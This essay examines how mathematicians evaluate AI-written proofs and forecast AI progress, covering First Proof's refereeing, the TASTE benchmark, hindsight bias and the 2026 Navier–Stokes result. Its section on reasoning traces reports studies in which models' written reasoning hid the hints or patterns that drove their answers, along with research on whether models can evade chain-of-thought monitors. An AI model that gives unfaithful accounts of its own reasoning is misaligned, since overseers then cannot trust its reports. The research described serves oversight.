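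The technique is called comparative judgment. A judge sees two items at a time and picks one, and a statistical model turns everyone's choices into a score for each item. In the usual model, if two proofs have scores *a* and *b*,

chance of choosing the first = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

Judges choose the higher-scoring proof 73 percent of the time when it leads by one point and 88 percent of the time when it leads by two.

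Comparisons may produce more agreement partly because judges don't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. They also pool many opinions, which can hide a lot of individual disagreement. Suppose each judge independently picks the better of two proofs 60 percent of the time. Two judges then agree on only 52 percent of pairs, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. But the majority of a panel of 39 such judges picks the better proof about 90 percent of the time, and two such panels agree on about 82 percent of pairs.

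An AI proof usually gets one to three careful readers, so the reliability of a large panel offers little reassurance about their judgments. Comparisons also need several proofs of the same theorem, which a new result rarely has, though repeated runs of an AI system can sometimes produce them.

Even judges who agree may have different reasons. Sa concluded in a doctoral thesis that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about why. Kinnear and Inglis (2025) asked undergraduates to rate the beauty of a proof and then gave them two tests of how well they understood it. Students who felt they understood the proof tended to find it more beautiful, but their test scores were barely related to their beauty ratings. If mathematicians are similar, they can admire an AI proof and feel enlightened by it without being able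 to use it for anything.

### First Proof's first round

Many of the most careful expert opinions on AI proofs come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how well AI systems answer questions that arise naturally in research. They posted ten questions with encrypted answers on February 5, 2026, and released the answers about a week later. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the mathematicians wanted problems that took some originality and not just a mixture of standard techniques.

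In the organizers' tests, public models proved two of the ten statements. During the week, outside groups that linked several models proved one more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted answers to all ten. Five of OpenAI's and six of Google DeepMind's appeared correct, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI systems together at least partly solved as many as eight.

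The organizers did not grade these answers or control how people produced them. OpenAI wrote in *First Proof submissions* that it had used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts on some problems. Correctness was also hard to check, because the models' answers would overstate a published result or contain a mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organizers, said that the correct solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". Howlett notes that originality is even harder to judge than correctness, and quotes Litt as saying, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent."

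### What the referees said in later rounds

The organizers ran every test in the second round themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, explain that they accepted only public models and programs that call them, and only if they could publish the code, the logs and the answers. Each system had 24 hours for ten new problems, with no human help. Four took part: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three harnesses from academic teams. (A harness is a program that calls a model many times and checks its work.)

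Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written each one. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Seventeen solutions passed by getting one of the top two grades, and they covered seven of the ten problems. A correct and comprehensible solution had to get at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written or cited. A passing grade is therefore almost no evidence of insight, but the organizers also asked the experts to comment on novelty and exposition.

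ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 6, about lattices, was essentially flawless and followed the same general strategy as the human solution, but one referee found it written "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Three systems passed on problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them never cited his paper, though both kept his labels and one followed parts of the paper line by line. The editors criticized one of these solutions for "grinding through" an approximation without explaining its computations. They were much more impressed by the harness ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, about an equation with random noise. It used a known lemma differently from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result.

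Problem 3 shows how a solution can contain something new and still miss the main idea. In this problem, some weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability *p*. The task is to find every *p* for which the kept weights total at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are. With three equal weights and *p* = 0.4, at least two must be kept to reach a total of 0.4. This happens 35.2 percent of the time, so 0.4 fails. Before the test, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, wrote that their main contribution was to notice a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old statement about sums of numbers. Through this connection, a known partial result on the conjecture settles every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

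ProofCouncil never made the connection, although its central tool was a special case of the conjecture in slightly different notation. It proved the inequality when *p* is 1 divided by a whole number, and when *p* is 2 divided by a whole number of at least 6, which appears to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions. Someone who counted new results would give this solution credit even though it lacks the authors' insight.

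The referees mostly agreed about correctness, though they debated whether to reject one solution to problem 8 or ask for major revisions, because it had a gap that would take substantial work to fill. They agreed less about style. On problem 7, some thought ProofCouncil's solution was closest to what a mathematician would write, and others chose ChatGPT's.

For the third round, in October, reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and a system using only an open-weight model none. According to First Proof (2026), only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's had negative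 average scores for exposition. Separate scores keep bad writing from lowering the grade for the mathematics, but none of the three measures whether a solution contains a new idea.

### Models as judges of research

Language models can also grade proofs, but the value of a grade depends on what the model compares. The team behind the Ansatz harness had a second model check the harness's third-round answers, but that model only compared them with the published answers and did not review the proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a stricter test, which compares automatic checkers' verdicts with those of the second round's referees. Even a checker that always agreed with the referees would judge only whether a proof is correct.

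In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge how promising research is before anyone has done it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

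Baig and colleagues found that researchers initially agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, they agreed 49 percent of the time overall, but 68 percent of the time when counting only judgments made with strong confidence. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the label on these pairs 77 percent of the time, so that figure describes agreement on only the clearest cases.

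The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60 percent by luck, so this score alone is weak evidence of judgment. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, because its score rose from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 percent at the highest setting, and it rose similarly in a version of the test that presented one proposal at a time. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at several effort levels improved in both versions.

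Models also made mistakes that have nothing to do with research. Baig and colleagues report in the full paper on *TASTE* that reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

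### What an expert's label can stand for

The labels in TASTE record which proposals some experienced researchers preferred, so they are useful for testing whether a model could stand in for a colleague's quick opinion. They cannot show which proposal would have worked, because nobody carried the proposals out. Si and colleagues found that ratings of AI ideas fell once researchers had done the experiments, so a model that predicted the results perfectly might disagree with many expert labels.

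Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23 percent of cases, they had different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new conditions. In another 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment would settle. In 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. More time would probably prevent some misreadings, but it would not remove the differences in values.

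One alternative is to use citations as the label. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a benchmark that ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. This method needs no experts and measures what happened after publication, but it has the usual weaknesses of citation counts.

### Problems that look easy afterward

Knowing a solution changes how hard the problem seems. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who knew the outcome rated it more likely than people who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

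Litt described the same danger in his interview with Epoch AI. He thinks the best way to judge a problem's difficulty is often to look at the structure of the finished proof, but he warned that this leads people to shift their standards, so that once a model finds a proof, they decide the problem can't have been very hard.

The second round of First Proof has a possible example. Ted Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński wrote beforehand that problem 1 had taken them several days. A referee later said that an expert who knew certain recent papers well could solve it in a few hours. The referee may have known those papers better than Slaman and Kalociński did, but by then had also seen solutions that used similar ideas.

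Evaluators can also change their standards deliberately. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that evaluators of a human paper should subtract every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did the work by hand. This is a reasonable way to assess which contributions required a person. It would fail as a test for insight, because the same paper would lose credit with every better model. The chessboard coloring is still an insight even though any current model can reproduce it.

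### Marking work down because a machine did it

Judges may also react to who or what produced a proof. Inglis and Aberdein tested this kind of influence in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?* (2020) and found that social factors sometimes sway mathematicians' views of a proof's beauty. The name of an AI company probably has some effect on judges too.

But the effect could go in either direction. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses in the days after OpenAI's October release. Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative", although they relied on a trick from his own work, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. Tim Santens had considered another of the results "complete science fiction". These mathematicians knew that a machine had written the proofs and still praised them. But they volunteered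 these early reactions, so we can't infer what a typical specialist thought, or what the same people would think after a careful reading.

### Three remedies and their costs

Litt suggests asking whether we would be excited about the result if a human had written it. This question is easy to ask and exposes plain prejudice against machines. It does little to correct for hindsight, because human proofs also look easier once we have read them. It also doesn't specify which human to imagine, and a proof that would be remarkable from a student might be routine from someone who had read all the literature, as a model more or less has.

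Blind grading is more reliable but much more expensive. First Proof's referees did not know which AI system had written a solution, but they knew that all the solutions came from AI. To test for bias against machines, the organizers would have to mix in human solutions. Referees could still recognize the AI solutions by their style. They complained about missing figures and odd adverbs, and one referee described a solution as the "least like a mathematician". An editor could rewrite every solution in the same style, but might add or remove ideas.

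Even without these additions, thirty experts spent two days together on 39 solutions of at most 12 pages, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, one person would need about five working years to check the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release. Many of the manuscripts would take longer because there is no human solution to compare them with. Martin Hairer, a First Proof organizer, says of AI proofs in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) that it is "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right".

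The third remedy is to record how difficult and interesting a problem is before anyone sees an AI solution. First Proof asked its contributors to do this. The table compares six of their estimates with the results.

| Problem in the second round | Human effort, as stated beforehand | AI solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | several days | 3 of 4 |
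| 4, geometry | two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, operator algebras | two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random equations | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | four to five months | 2 of 3 |

Rating difficulty in advance stops people from deciding later that problem 6 was easy. But the ratings are a poor forecast of what AI can solve, since two systems solved the problem that had taken months and none made substantial progress on problem 4. The contributors also knew their own solutions, so hindsight may have affected their estimates. People rating an open problem don't have that hindsight, but they have less information to base their ratings on.

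In January 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that mathematics had a refereeing crisis, with far more papers than anyone could referee carefully. He blamed much of it on incentives in academic mathematics, but thought AI was making it worse. Nonsense he could once spot in ten seconds now took him a few minutes. Among the junk papers on the Hodge conjecture that he had counted, the worst had a reasonable introduction, and he had to turn to the middle to find statements that made no sense. He hoped models could also help check papers.

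Even if models catch the errors, someone still has to choose which correct papers deserve a careful reading. Advance ratings can help with this choice and take little effort. A specialist who posts an open problem can add a paragraph on how valuable a solution would be and which approaches have failed, and readers can use that paragraph to judge every later attempt.

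## What a solved problem shows about the AI system

Forecasters also use a solved problem as evidence about the system that solved it. When mathematicians read the solution and find only a grind, many people reason as follows:

1. The system reached this result by grinding.
2. Grinding does not carry over to problems that need new ideas.
3. The result is therefore weak evidence of how AI systems will do on those problems.

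If the first two statements are true, the third is reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a system can only grind and that it can also come up with ideas. If grinding is enough to solve a problem, a system that can only grind might succeed 20 percent of the time, and one that also has ideas 25 percent. A success then raises the forecaster's confidence that the system has ideas from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If the problem needs an idea, the chances might be 1 and 10 percent, and a success raises that confidence to 91 percent. These numbers are invented, but they also show that success on a problem that grinding can solve is not evidence that a system lacks ideas.

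### Burnham's question and Litt's reply

In the conversation that Epoch AI published, Burnham worried about forecasting. He imagined an AI solution to an open problem that used nothing beyond what Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already done on the last problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a solution would give forecasters no reason to expect more from AI than before.

Litt's reply was mostly about the value of the work. He said that many great mathematicians of the 18th and 19th centuries were great calculators, and that an eighth grader with a pocket calculator can now do much of what they did. He thinks people are wrong to dismiss the proof of the four-color theorem, and that mathematicians should prove things by any means necessary. Burnham agreed that grinding is legitimate in mathematics, but this doesn't answer his question about forecasting.

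Some of Litt's other remarks are more directly relevant to the second premise. He sees a continuum between applying a known technique and developing a new one, since a new technique may consist of a hundred known things put together. He rarely solves a problem with one brilliant idea, and when an idea comes to him in the night, he has usually spent months on the problem first. He also thinks grand theories depend on a lot of ordinary work, in which many people go through examples and notice patterns that someone later turns into definitions. If he is right, a system that can grind through a million examples can do part of the work that leads to new ideas.

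He did not think this was enough, and he wasn't sure that time is the only ingredient. He also doubted that the models of January 2026 could get to know an unfamiliar mathematical object by playing with it, as people do, unless developers trained a new model. He named some signs that would change his mind: an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, a new theory, or a technique with no precursor that he could find in the literature. An enormous proof by casework would not count, because people had already produced such proofs with computers.

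### What one question tests in a person and in a model

A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad illustrates Litt's point that a model may already have the intermediate result that a person has to discover. Alice chooses a rule for joining cities by roads, and Bob then places infinitely many cities, no three on a line. Alice wins if the roads connect all the cities and never cross. She can win by joining two cities whenever no other city lies in the circle whose diameter is the segment between them.

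Contestants had to think of this rule themselves. Specialists call the resulting network a Gabriel graph, and its properties appear in language models' training data. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 report commissioned by the AI company xAI, describes how xAI's Grok 4 Heavy used these properties and got further than earlier models. One step in the model's proof works only for finitely many cities, so the proof was incomplete. A contestant who came up with the rule would have shown creativity, but the model's attempt mostly showed recall of the literature.

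FrontierMath's ratings were meant to measure creativity separately from background and calculation. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's scores fell as the ratings for background and calculation rose, but not as the rating for creativity rose. This suggests that problems are not hard for the model for all the same reasons they are hard for people.

This may be because, as Litt's account suggests, the raters judged how much a person would have to invent, while a model that recalls the missing step doesn't have to invent anything. The model could also have been creative enough for all the problems, but the first explanation is simpler. Litt adds that the people who write benchmark problems are busy and usually choose questions they already know how to answer, so existing techniques are enough. Some write about a field in which they are not experts, and the resulting problems are hard only for them.

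The Grok 4 report supports another explanation, which is that a long calculation can replace a clever step. One competition problem rotates the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 by 60 degrees counterclockwise around the origin and asks where the two curves cross in the lower right quarter of the plane. The models applied the formula for a rotation and substituted one equation into the other, which gives

3*x*⁴ + 2√3*x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3*x* + 40 = 0

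and then they solved this equation. A clever student notices that the rotated parabola is also the mirror image of the original in the line *y* = −√3*x*. Points on that line stay where they are in the reflection, so wherever the line meets one parabola, it meets the other too. The student only has to solve *x*² + √3*x* − 4 = 0, which is a factor of the longer equation, and gets *x* = (√19 − √3)/2.

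A harder problem is to find the probability that a random line through a regular hexagon crosses two opposite sides. The official solution works up from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon, while Grok 4 computed a quadruple integral. A rater who had the official solution in mind might well give the problem a high mark for creativity, but a solver that can reliably compute the integral can solve it without creativity.

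Both sets of findings are now out of date. In 2025 Grok 4 had the top score on three school competitions, 88 percent, but its best score in an independent test on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad was 21 percent. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which compares 18 months of AI forecasts with events, reports that models reached 94 percent on FrontierMath by September. Todd had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters. Models now fail so few of the problems that the ratings can no longer show much about which ones are hard for them. The harder tests are now lists of unsolved problems such as FrontierMath Erdős, where the best model solved two of 68 with one attempt at each.

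In the Grok 4 report, Epoch AI suggested that the most interesting thing to watch for was whether models would begin to solve such problems more conceptually. A score doesn't show how a model solved a problem, so someone has to read the solutions or the reasoning that led to them.

### Reasoning traces as evidence of how a model worked

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. It seems ideal as evidence for the first premise because it might show how many approaches the model tried and why it chose the one that worked.

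The best-studied example is the trace for the unit distance problem, which OpenAI (2026) published in abridged form with the proof in May. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof, noticed that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. One passage suggests that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, raises the possibility that this could lead to counterexamples, and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." The trace also gives a clue to why the model built its towers of fields from steps of degree three, although steps of degree two would have made the notation simpler. Alon and colleagues point to a line about "nuisances" that go away with degree three.

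Shankar concluded that the model has some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots, and a tendency to attempt constructions. These abilities are quite different, and the trace doesn't distinguish between them.

Timothy Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky, while he expected a proof to need a major new idea. He doesn't claim that the model got lucky. He saw no obvious sign in the trace that AI explores possible ideas less efficiently than people do, but he noted that there might be a lot more thought behind each written step.

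Experiments on simpler tasks support this caution. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other arguments instead. Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint in the prompt changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

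Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compares a model's explanation with its internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its explanation described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

These models are old and the tasks are short. A model can add two small numbers or pick an option without writing anything down, so its text can easily leave out what mattered. It is much less likely to find a long proof that way. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without it. The trace of a proof search is therefore likely to show which constructions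 the model tried, but it is less reliable evidence of why the model tried them.

Even the list of attempts may be incomplete when a company edits the trace. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem, not the original output. A summary usually shortens or drops the failures, which an evaluator would need to count to judge how much of the work was search. OpenAI also measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing. Repeated runs like these give better evidence than a trace does about whether the first success was luck.

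### The Navier–Stokes problem with a smooth force

Litt's forecasts from January 2026 let us test the second premise against events. He predicted that AI would autonomously solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems in the next ten years. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and by January people had solved one. Litt expected that anyone, human or AI, would solve at most one more in the decade, and he gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15 percent chance. He reasoned that the tasks AI could do, or seemed about to do, were not the main obstacles to proving great conjectures.

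On September 8, a little over seven months later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof with a Lean formalization. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that can't be compressed:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* an outside force. The official problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

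- **A and B:** with no outside force, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly keeps moving smoothly forever. A is about unlimited space, and B about a space that repeats periodically.
- **C and D:** the motion can break down, in unlimited space (C) or in a periodic one (D). Here the solver may apply an outside force, as long as it is smooth.

OpenAI's system proved C and D. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

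According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assume that a fluid would break down with or without it. But including the force lets the solver choose a flow first and then define the force as whatever the equations require, as in the October manuscript about computing with fluids. For a flow that breaks down, this usually fails because the force becomes infinite too. For example, if the speed grows like 1/(*T* − *t*) as the time *t* approaches *T*, the acceleration grows like 1/(*T* − *t*)². The hard part is finding a flow in which the enormous terms in the equations cancel almost exactly and leave a smooth force. OpenAI's solution uses a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thinner and thinner thread.

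Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed this approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, into a cascade that develops a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was not smooth. Most specialists took a different approach, based on computer simulations with strict limits on the errors. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

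### How OpenAI directed its agents

OpenAI began on September 1, after its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on a few easier questions, assigning statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier questions by proving that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It moved agents to that problem from the other Millennium problems, put the Euler solution in their prompts, and used its coding agent Codex to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others.

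The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the start, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. Work on Navier–Stokes alone used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models write in). At three words per four tokens, reading all that text at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 740 years. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

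This was a very large guided search. Nobody can tell from the size of the record how much of the search was trial and error, because a few messages may have contained the important ideas.

OpenAI's rumor turned out to be about Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had worked privately for about a year on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, using several AI models, including OpenAI's. They proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force and announced the result about 12 hours before OpenAI's release. OpenAI credits them with proving that result first and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

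According to Quanta, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to work he and Alpöge did with the company's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of this work before its release, and points out that the proofs are very different, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he works at Anthropic. Bubeck has called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Forkast.

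The rumor matters for forecasting even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, because knowing that a problem can be solved is a useful hint. After the unit distance result, Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques to settle another old question of Erdős's, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had already thought about it quite a bit. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that people try harder "once you know that something might be possible". The rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems was false, but it led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on one that was within reach.

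### What the forecasts missed

Whether the Navier–Stokes result refutes Litt's prediction depends on what "autonomously" means. People chose the problem, divided up the statements, and decided when to move agents and share insights. But OpenAI mentions no mathematical ideas from its staff, and Litt clearly didn't expect anything like this within a year.

The result doesn't show that the second premise is false, because grinding may have been enough for statements C and D. Forkast reports that Terence Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending Alpöge and Buckmaster's approach from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes. If he is right, a route to the result already existed, and the agents followed it further and faster than anyone else had.

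But in that case the premise doesn't help a forecaster much, because people can't reliably tell which problems need new ideas until someone has solved them. In January almost anyone would have said that Navier–Stokes needed new ideas, and would have concluded that skill at grinding had no bearing on it. Litt made a related point when he told Epoch AI that an AI solution is partly a sign that the system is capable and partly a sign that the problem was easy.

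Forecasts therefore depend as much on how many hard-looking problems are easy in this sense as on how inventive the systems are. In January Litt saw some evidence that there were few such problems, since famous conjectures rarely turn out to have short proofs and AI had not yet solved any interesting ones. By May he suspected that mathematicians were about to discover quite a few more of these easy problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students then spend less time on it. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

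The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against Litt's estimate of a 15 percent chance of one within ten years. If that chance had been spread evenly over that period, the chance of a proof in the first ten months would have been about 1.3 percent. Because Alpöge guided the work, the proof does not count against a prediction about autonomous AI.

Litt was partly right about what a proof would look like. He expected it to imitate a known proof of the analogous statement for curves over finite fields, and he expected difficulty because some of the steps make no sense for whole numbers. Alpöge did start from such a proof, but it was Stepanov's, and Litt had André Weil's in mind. Litt also expected the proof to need objects and theories that did not exist yet. The chains of theta lifts may count as new objects, but too few people understand them to settle the question.

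It is also hard to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. By Alpöge's account, Claude proposed the step that would most surprise other mathematicians. OpenAI's agents tried the Riemann hypothesis in September and did not solve it before the company moved them to Navier–Stokes. Their failure suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but the evidence is weak because the agents had only a few days and ran on a different model.

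Litt had also bet, at odds of 3 to 1, that by early 2030 no AI system would be able to regularly write papers good enough for the *Annals* without human help and for about $100,000 a paper. In May, Gowers said he would have recommended the unit distance paper to that journal. One such paper does not settle the bet, and the Navier–Stokes proof cost far more than the limit, but AI reached the required quality years before the deadline.

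### Whether AI has built a new theory

A narrower form of the second premise is that AI systems solve problems but do not create the theories that some problems need. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay published in August on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, makes this case. It sorts the summer's AI results into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture, and new applications of known techniques, such as the unit distance construction. The essay counts choosing a direction and seeing an unexpected connection as real creativity, but argues that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem.

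The essay also mentions that Anthropic had just published an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. There was a proof three months later. The Navier–Stokes result came within weeks and fits the essay's categories well enough, since it shows that smooth motion can break down and builds on an existing method. The Riemann proof confirms a statement that most people believed, so it is not a counterexample, but it could still be a new application of known techniques.

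Assessments since August have mostly agreed with the essay about theories. Xie's survey of the October manuscripts found several new devices but no new foundational theory. Goldberg wrote in September that AI was solving major problems without adding any understanding. She expects AI solutions to dominate mathematics for about 20 years. After that, she expects people will have to supply the key ideas for further progress, because she doubts that AI will ever be able to supply them. De Toffoli and Duede argue that the Navier–Stokes proof provided an answer but not yet a solution. They quote the Clay Institute's reason for wanting a proof, that it gives understanding as well as certainty.

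In a passage that opens Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Scott Aaronson writes that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems. His claim is about proofs, so he and the Schneier essay could both be right, though they sound opposed. A forecaster who wants to know which open problems AI will solve should follow Aaronson and count every success, including the grinds. The essay's claim matters more for predicting whether AI will open up new fields.

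Predictions about AI building theories differ widely. The Schneier essay guesses that AI will become capable of this kind of creativity "sooner rather than later". Gowers guessed in May that it would soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The word "ever" makes Goldberg's forecast the boldest, and doubts about what AI could do in mathematics have often proved wrong in 2026.

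Litt's list of signs from January is a fairer test than any of these guesses, because he wrote it before the results came in. The results so far come closest to his last sign, a technique with no precursor in the literature. The reduction to measurable colorings in OpenAI's manuscript on coloring the plane is a good candidate, since Xie found no precedent for it, but specialists have yet to confirm that none exists.
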